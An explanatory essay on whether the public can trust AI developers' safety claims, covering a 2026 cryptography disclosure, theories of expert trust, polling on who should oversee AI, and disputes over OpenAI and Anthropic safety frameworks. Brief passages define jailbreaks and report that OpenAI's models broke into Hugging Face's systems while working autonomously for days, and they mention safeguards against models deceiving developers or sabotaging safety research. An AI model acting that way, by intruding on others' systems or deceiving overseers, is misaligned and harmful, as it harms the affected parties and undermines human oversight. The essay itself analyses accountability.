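# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims, and who has the expertise to oversee AI

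## Why safety claims about AI are hard to check

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Because their models can write software, find security holes and help with laboratory science, these developers regularly claim that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps some risk acceptably low. Customers, legislators and voters have to decide how far to believe these safety claims, but hardly any of them can repeat the tests behind the claims. People disagree about who should do the checking. Some would leave it to the companies, which know their models best. Others would give it to governments, which answer for public safety, or to private bodies outside both.

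Most safety claims come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might check whether the model can break into a simulated company network, or measure how often it deceives a user. Developers run most of these tests themselves before releasing a model, but they sometimes invite a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both developer and government that tests models or reviews a developer's evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, looking for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

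The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The developer writes the framework, can rewrite it, and usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

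The developer publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) with the model, describing its evaluations and safeguards. These cards can run to more than a hundred pages, but they cover only what the developer chose to test and report, and readers rarely get the raw transcripts.

Many of the safeguards are meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them, for instance by putting the request in a story or a code. A universal jailbreak works across most restricted requests, so finding one can defeat a whole layer of protection. A developer can truthfully report that skilled testers spent a thousand hours looking for one and found none, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

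### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a claim that almost no reader could check. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematics that keeps bank logins and messages private. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies named no affected algorithm and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

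Government agencies had commented on the discoveries before the companies' statement of 5 December. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that these discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the finding. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms, and said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, *UK cyber agency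 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

The American wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that this is consistent with an attack that works today but costs so much that only a few organisations could run it.

A reader could infer from the companies' statement that they took the finding seriously, because they committed to the expensive step of moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan. A reader could not tell which systems were at risk, how much computing power an attack needs, or whether "immediate" meant weeks or years. The word "separately" also leaves unclear whether OpenAI's researchers started from nothing or from a hint, which matters a good deal. *AI Labs Have Reportedly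 Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report of 7 December that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. The dates that the companies withheld would help to settle whether OpenAI had a hint.

The British confirmation came from an agency that had no product to sell. But Whitehouse did not make clear whether NCSC staff had reproduced the result or were passing on an American assessment, and referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

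Some outside experts worked out more. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the NSA's technical guidance, which told operators to look for algorithms outside the approved lists. Its examples included elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA, the other main family of algorithms behind today's web encryption. That left the smaller 256-bit curves, which Valsorda concluded were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Five days later, the New York Times report also named elliptic-curve cryptography. If its sources are right, Valsorda identified the affected family from a list of exceptions, without any access, but only someone who already knew the NSA's standing advice could have done so. Other people guessed, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026)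 described online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The price of bitcoin plunged.

The companies had a respectable reason for secrecy, because the details that would let an outsider check the claim would also help an attacker exploit the weakness. They had been much more open in July, when no system in use was at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named both of its targets, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. The HAWK attack was very easy to verify, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and watch it recover the keys. The AES result was harder to verify, because a computer can check a formal proof of it but a human expert still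 has to judge whether the theorem is stated correctly. The same conflict between checking and safety comes up whenever a developer finds a jailbreak or tests whether a model will help with weapons, since a full account of the work would partly serve as instructions for misuse.

### Credence goods and trustworthiness

The safety of an AI system is what economists call a credence quality, one that a buyer cannot judge even after use. By contrast, a shopper can see the colour of a shirt before paying and finds out how tinned fish tastes afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who described credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), gave the example of having an appendix removed, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. The surgeon who recommends the operation also sells it, and so may be tempted to recommend it when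 it isn't needed.

The safety of an AI model is largely a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge it even after using the model. They soon find out whether a model writes good code, but not whether its safeguards would stop a determined terrorist, because a year without incident could mean either that the model is safe or that nobody has yet misused an unsafe one. Some safety claims are easier to refute than to confirm. For example, a hobbyist could refute a developer's claim that its safeguards are robust by publishing a universal jailbreak.

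The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes the trust people give from the trustworthiness of the person or institution receiving it, which consists of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. People sometimes trust the untrustworthy, as investors did with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, or distrust the trustworthy, as some parents do with perfectly good doctors. O'Neill therefore thinks that more trust is a poor goal, and that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. Polls about AI companies measure trust, which a company could raise by advertising without changing its models. O'Neill also holds that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. The December statement does fairly well by that standard, since the companies said openly that they were holding things back. Their openness did less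 to support the reassurance they also gave, which readers had to take on faith.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A reader who can't judge a claim can still try to judge the people who make it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and identified five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement among experts, appraisal by other experts, interests and biases, and track record. The cryptography affair involved such a disagreement. In posts collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Valsorda, who had not been briefed, thought RSA might be fine as a stopgap.

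Laypeople mostly can't assess the premises of a technical argument, but they can see which experts answer objections and which avoid them. Judging experts this way favors those who are fluent and penalizes those who have promised to keep quiet. Valsorda set out his reasoning line by line, while Prince said he couldn't give the details yet. Valsorda does better by this standard, though Prince may have known more.

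Goldman pointed out that agreement among experts adds little when they don't judge independently. If a thousand devoted followers repeat their guru's opinion, they add no evidence for it. Eight technology companies endorsed the NSA's advice, including Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, and three US agencies and the NCSC confirmed the problem or called for action. As far as outsiders can tell, all twelve statements trace back to the same private disclosures.

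Degrees, prizes and peer review show a layperson what other experts think of an expert. But the layperson then has to know which of those experts are good judges, and the method fails altogether if they can't see the work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian writes that academic cryptographers were largely silent about the unpublished findings. As he understood it, those who knew about the findings had promised secrecy and risked losing their access if they talked.

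*Interests and biases.* It makes sense to trust experts less when they gain from being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI were both aiming for very large stock-market listings, as Axios had reported in September, and both wanted to continue doing cryptographic research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had by then shut that research down and proposed rules for any that continued. Officials wanted calm, and one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "the world is not ending" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

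Nearly everyone who knows enough about frontier AI to check safety claims has some stake in it. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero considers situations where all the experts may have interests that differ from the listener's, and thinks these may be the usual ones. He adds that lacking good grounds to trust someone is different from having good grounds to distrust them. People with a stake in a claim are often right about it. Many cryptographers regard the NSA as a hostile actor, yet Soghoian judged it the most useful source of technical information one week. Finding experts with no money at stake would not be enough either. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

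*Track record* is probably the best of the five. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. But this requires predictions whose outcomes the public can see, and the most serious AI risks are rare events that may never have happened before. A developer's record with its last model is also only a rough guide to its next one, which will be more capable.

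*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a more radical critique. It accepts that laypeople can't settle technical disputes themselves, and also doubts that judging the experts will reliably give them better-justified beliefs. That seems too pessimistic where there is a public track record, but it is close to the truth for claims like December's. For those claims, effort is better spent giving someone competent the access to check them than teaching the public to judge them from outside.

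### How much an announcement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is safe, and that developers of safe models always announce "safe". Everything then depends on how often developers of unsafe models make the same announcement. If they do so 90% of the time, the probability that the model is safe, given the announcement, is

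0.80 × 1 / (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 82%.

Suppose 80% of models are safe and their developers always announce that they are. If developers of unsafe models almost always announce "safe" too, a reader learns almost nothing from the announcement. If they do so only 20% of the time, the probability that a model announced as safe is actually safe rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.04), or about 95%. The wording of the announcement is the same in both cases, so a safety claim is informative only to the extent that a false one would have hurt the developer or been caught.

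A crude model of the temptation to lie shows where the 90% or the 20% might come from. A developer that knows its model is unsafe gains *G* by announcing that it is safe, and loses *L* if it is caught, which happens with probability *p*. Lying is profitable whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the gain is $100 million and the loss is $1 billion, the chance of exposure has to be above 10% for honesty to be more profitable. Penalties do less to prevent sincere mistakes, which also count as false announcements. Better tests and a second reviewer reduce those mistakes.

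Similarly, a second body's confirmation adds evidence only if that body tests the claim itself. Suppose a reader is already 95% sure that a claim is true, and the second body always confirms true claims but also confirms false ones 20% of the time. Its confirmation raises the reader's confidence to about 99% if it did its own tests, but leaves it at 95% if it merely repeats what the developer told it.

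The formula also shows that a clean record raises confidence slowly. Suppose a safe model never causes a disaster and an unsafe one has a 1% chance of causing one each year. Ten years without a disaster would raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to about 82%, roughly the same increase as the nearly worthless announcement produced in a day.

### Four conditions for oversight

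An overseer is useful if it makes a developer's false or mistaken claims more likely to be discovered and increases the consequences for the developer when they are. To do this, it needs expertise, access, independence and authority.

Expertise means knowing enough to judge, and it can be the only thing a court lacks. A judge has no stake in the outcome and can order a developer to hand over documents and issue a binding ruling, but may still not know whether an evaluation was any good.

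Access to the evidence means being able to examine the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards off, and to read the full test results as well as the system card. A regulator could have first-rate engineers, no ties to industry and the power to ban a product, but if its founding law entitled it only to what developers publish, it would have known no more in December than everyone else.

Independence means not relying on the party being judged for money, future work or goodwill. A developer's own safety committee, if the company lets it stop a launch, has everything else an overseer needs but is not independent. An overseer can also lose its independence through regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, perhaps because its staff hope to work for them later. The risk is high in frontier AI because the people with the most expertise have often worked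 for a developer. It also applies to private auditors, such as those that the proposed FRONTIER Act would license in the United States. An audit is a structured check by an outsider of whether a developer's claims are true or whether it follows its own rules, and an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them.

Authority means being able to act on the result of a safety check by delaying a release, ordering a repair or imposing a fine. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing and research body for frontier AI, has nearly everything an overseer needs except this authority. It employs specialists, the state funds it, and developers have given it models to test before release, but the developer decides what to do if the institute's testers find something dangerous.

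## Whom the public trusts, according to surveys

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, yet about half would let it make the final decision in a safety dispute with an AI company, and few would let the company decide. Pollsters asked Americans versions of these questions many times in 2025 and 2026, and the answers varied considerably with the wording.

### Confidence in government and companies

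The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI "effectively", while 5% had quite a bit or a great deal. For US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly", 59% had little or no confidence and 8% had quite a bit or a great deal.

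Pew asked about regulating AI effectively but developing it responsibly, so this result doesn't show a narrow lead for the companies. Effective regulation depends mostly on competence, while responsible development depends mostly on motives and care. Someone who considers the companies brilliant but reckless would rate them poorly on Pew's question, which offered no way to credit their brilliance.

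Doubt about the government had risen only slightly, from 62% in August 2024, but Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after the inauguration, in which 54% of Republicans but already only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. Much of the confidence people report in AI regulation is probably approval of whoever is in office, since neither group can have learned much about the government's technical ability in two months.

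Overall doubt was about as high before the current administration, though. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, nearly the same share as in 2023.

Other pollsters get similar results for the companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24% had some or a lot. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Pew's comparable figure, which includes people with "some" confidence, is 33%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so it bears less directly on developers' safety claims than the other two polls' questions do.

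### Who should have the last word

The polling firm Verasight questioned 1,690 US adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) on 18 and 19 June, the month the US government suspended two Anthropic models. When asked about safety disputes in general, 49% thought the government should have the final say even if AI companies disagreed, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. (Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives the companies' share as 16%.) Democrats and Republicans preferred the government at almost the same rate, 53% and 52%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

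Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the model in the current dispute was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That last answer was arguably the best one, since few outsiders can check a claim that a model is safe.

Other surveys find broad support for government action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of 1,330 US citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. When asked to choose, 52% said Washington rather than the states should take the lead. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which goes further than a voluntary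 accord like the White House's of September 2026. In a poll that autumn by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

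If 67% of adults doubt the government, as in Pew's survey, and 49% want it to have the final say, as in Verasight's, as few as 67 + 49 − 100 = 16% could hold both views. Anthropic (2026) put both kinds of question to the same people, through a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of these, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, and 19% trusted state and local government. So at least 71 − 20 − 19 = 32% wanted government involved while trusting neither level of it. Anthropic has a stake in these results, which it linked to its own proposals for regulation, though the survey found that AI companies were trusted least, at 15%.

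### Why people want a government they doubt to decide

The puzzle is partly explained if people doubt the government's willingness to regulate more than its ability. Someone who expects Washington to do nothing will have little confidence that it will regulate effectively, and will also want it to do more. The Annenberg respondents who answered "too little" may well think this way. So does Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who complained to the Associated Press that the government was just going to let the companies do whatever they wanted. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that about two-thirds of Americans were sceptical that government policy would ensure appropriate use, which is also a prediction about policy more than a judgement of anyone's expertise. Pew's word "effectively" covers both kinds of doubt.

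People may also think that knowing the most doesn't give someone the right to decide. A resident can find the town's planning office slow and ignorant and still not want builders to approve their own plans. Verasight's question comes close to testing this, because the answer in favour of the companies included the reason that "they understand the technology better than regulators". Only 15% chose it. But Verasight didn't ask people for their reasons, and it had just asked them whether the companies' proposals for regulation were self-serving, which may have made some of them more suspicious.

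Better evidence comes from Switzerland, where the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, surveyed 734 residents of the French-speaking region before a citizens' assembly in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. Yet when asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% named the Swiss government and only 17% named independent oversight bodies such as expert committees. The survey may overstate trust in universities, because a university sent the questionnaire and only about a tenth of the 7,000 recipients replied.

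The surveys give less support to the theory that people see government merely as the lesser evil. In Anthropic's survey, trust in the federal government was only five points higher than trust in AI companies, and in Pew's, people trusted the companies slightly more. Gaps like these can't explain a preference of 49% to 15%. The theory is more plausible as a claim about motives. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Anyone who thinks the companies are mainly serving themselves has a reason not to let them judge themselves, however much the companies know.

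Many people want someone other than AI companies to check AI systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey in which 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. Respondents could favour more than one. In Anthropic's survey, independent experts were also the most trusted to make decisions about AI, at 43%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on AI, asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. They ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above technology companies.

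This is probably the best-supported explanation, in that people consistently choose independent testers when pollsters offer them. But "independent experts" is an attractive phrase, and the pollsters didn't say who would appoint and pay them. Support is also lower when people have to choose among several options. When Anthropic asked people to pick the three best ways of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, fewer than chose legal liability for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%). Not everyone would accept the experts' verdict, either. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

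### How far the wording drives the answers

Two Fox News polls of about 1,000 registered voters each seem to contradict Verasight. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that the tech industry was the most popular choice to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the industry than to the federal government. The table compares their figures with the others. A dash means the pollster did not offer that choice or reported no figure for it.

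| Question | Government | Companies | Independent experts | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final say in safety disputes (Verasight, June 2026) | 49% | 15% | – | 35% |
| Who should regulate AI (Balara, December 2025) | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | 28% | – | – |
| Who should have a great deal of responsibility (Balara, May 2026) | Federal 51%, states 39% | 54% | – | – |
| Who should test AI before release (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 48% | 37% | 72% | – |
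| Who should write the rules (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 54% | Jointly 53%, each its own 16% | – | – |
| Main responsibility for governing AI (EPFL AI Center, 2025) | Swiss 31% | 6% | 17% | 27% |

The industry led in Fox's December 2025 survey only because Fox split the government into the states, Congress and the president, which together had 61%. The May question is ambiguous, because "responsibility" can mean a duty to make AI safe as well as the power to regulate it. A voter who wants to hold the companies to account could reasonably say that they have a great deal of responsibility.

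Opinions that change this much with the question are not very firm. In Fox's December poll, younger voters thought the tech industry should monitor its own creations. Six months later, in Verasight's survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to want the government to have the final say, at 58%. Verasight's most lopsided result was that 89% of adults would require independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, but respondents could only support or oppose the idea. Many might have said they were unsure if they could, as 35% did about the final say.

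Across most of these wordings, though, few people want each company to decide for itself. Only 16% in Gallup's survey would let each company write its own rules, about the same share as would give companies the final say in Verasight's survey.

### How the United States compares with other countries

The polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data about AI. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were almost as low. The global figure was 54%, and trust was highest in Singapore (81%), followed by Indonesia (76%).

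The American figure should not be taken too literally. In the same spring, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. But when Pew asked about confidence, only 29% had at least some in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026. It is much more likely that people answer a question about trust differently from one about degrees of confidence than that trust rose by 15 points and then fell by 19 within eighteen months.

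The ranking doesn't seem to reflect what governments can do. Britain has the AI Security Institute, yet only 39% of its people trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly. Ipsos probably measured trust in government generally, and perhaps how willing people in each country are to criticise their government to a pollster.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries about governments other than their own. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government.

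### How AI experts differ from the public

If the public's doubts came mainly from ignorance, people who understand AI should have fewer doubts. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults.

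Experts were nearly as pessimistic as the public about oversight, however. Among experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Similarly, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much. One academic told the interviewers that members of Congress at hearings "don't understand it at all", and someone at a private company doubted that responsibility much influenced what companies release and how quickly.

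Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups held similar views of the government. Financial interest is an obvious explanation for the gap, and it fits Goldman's advice to discount experts who gain from being believed. The gap could also arise because company staff see safety work that academics don't, or because people who distrust the industry are less likely to take a job in it. Pew's data can't separate these explanations, and its expert figures represent only those who chose to respond.

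### What people might think if they knew more

An opinion survey cannot show whether a developer or a regulator deserves trust, as O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness implies. Researchers can, however, find out whether opinions change when people have time and information.

EPFL's assembly brought together 40 residents for four days over two weekends, beginning with a day of learning about AI. They made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term public funding for research. This suggests that learning more does not put people off government oversight, but the trust survey came before the assembly, so it gives only a baseline. The members were also drawn from 177 survey respondents who had volunteered. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, and the organisers could only partly correct for this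 when they drew the final 40.

In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, October 2025), 202 people from across the United States discussed proposals for regulating AI. The organisers compared them with a control group of 273 people who had not taken part, which makes it easier to tell what deliberation changed. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance. The participants also discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, a subject fairly distant from frontier AI.

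Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in other Stanford forums, held in several countries, saw more benefits in AI after they read background material with lists of costs and benefits and discussed proposals. This does not necessarily mean they became more willing to believe developers, and participants' views may depend on who writes the background material.

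A few days of briefing would also not prepare citizens for every oversight task. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary citizens can set norms about safety and responsibility but should not diagnose technical incidents. Diagnosis has to happen quickly, while assemblies meet over long periods, and it requires specialised knowledge that their members usually lack.

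## Developers' safety commitments and how outsiders score them

Outsiders can judge a developer's track record without much technical skill by comparing what it promised with what it did. But the most important promises, which are in the safety frameworks, are harder to check than they look.

### How a test result leads to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a detailed example, aims to prevent severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.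 It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

| Step | What happens | What rests on OpenAI's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research | Which risks to track and where to set the thresholds |
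| Testing | Automated tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and experts sometimes investigate further | Which tests to run, which scores count as a warning, and whether to involve outsiders |
| Judging the model | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold | The whole decision, since scores inform it but don't settle it |
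| Judging the safeguards | The same group reads a report on how harm could happen, what would prevent it and what risk remains | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Deciding on release | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, accepts or rejects the group's advice | The whole decision, which leadership can also make without the group |
| Review | A committee of the board can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision | Whether to intervene |

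Every row includes something that OpenAI decides for itself, and its leadership also appoints the advisory group. The rule closest to being automatic halts development of a Critical model, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also writes. Some of this discretion is unavoidable, because nobody has a test that reliably shows whether a model could cause a disaster. Still, OpenAI could have said how good its safeguards had to be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the kinds of safeguards against misuse that OpenAI listed, but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

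Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

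In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection, such as account monitoring, are supposed to catch some of the rest. But the framework doesn't set a refusal rate that a model must reach, so readers can't tell why OpenAI thought 91.5% was enough.

Whether OpenAI halted development as promised is also debatable. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules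 post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Disputed promises

The original version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which makes the promise conditional (Anthropic, 2026). The company will delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

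Anthropic defended itself by arguing that a pledge to stop alone makes little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as one executive told TIME, according to Semafor. It also said that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

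Anthropic changed its promise openly, which is more honest than quietly ignoring it, so by O'Neill's standard it did better on honesty than on reliability. A promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the risk that a lone pause would hand the lead to a less careful company was not new.

OpenAI had loosened its own rules a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had earlier assessed safeguards by repeating its capability tests with them in place, so a powerful model with good safeguards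 might have passed under the old rule too. OpenAI has also promised that if it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, it will say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated that way, and acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that its own safety framework requires against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

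OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and that Codex had not shown this ability in tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The framework's description of the cybersecurity risk mentions long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI's reading, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. On balance, the wording favors the Midas Project. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

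In May OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond what the law requires. Having two documents might prevent courts from enforcing the more ambitious promises, though a court might not accept the separation.

The argument about autonomy resumed in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models involved had worked independently for days, which OpenAI had said Codex could not do. He and other critics also thought that the models met the definition of Critical and that OpenAI should therefore have halted their development. But he conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute about which flaws a model must be able to exploit. OpenAI did not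 answer Nolan's specific questions about this (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) and promised a technical report after a review. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had rated the earlier models below that level.

Outsiders can't always establish even simple facts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

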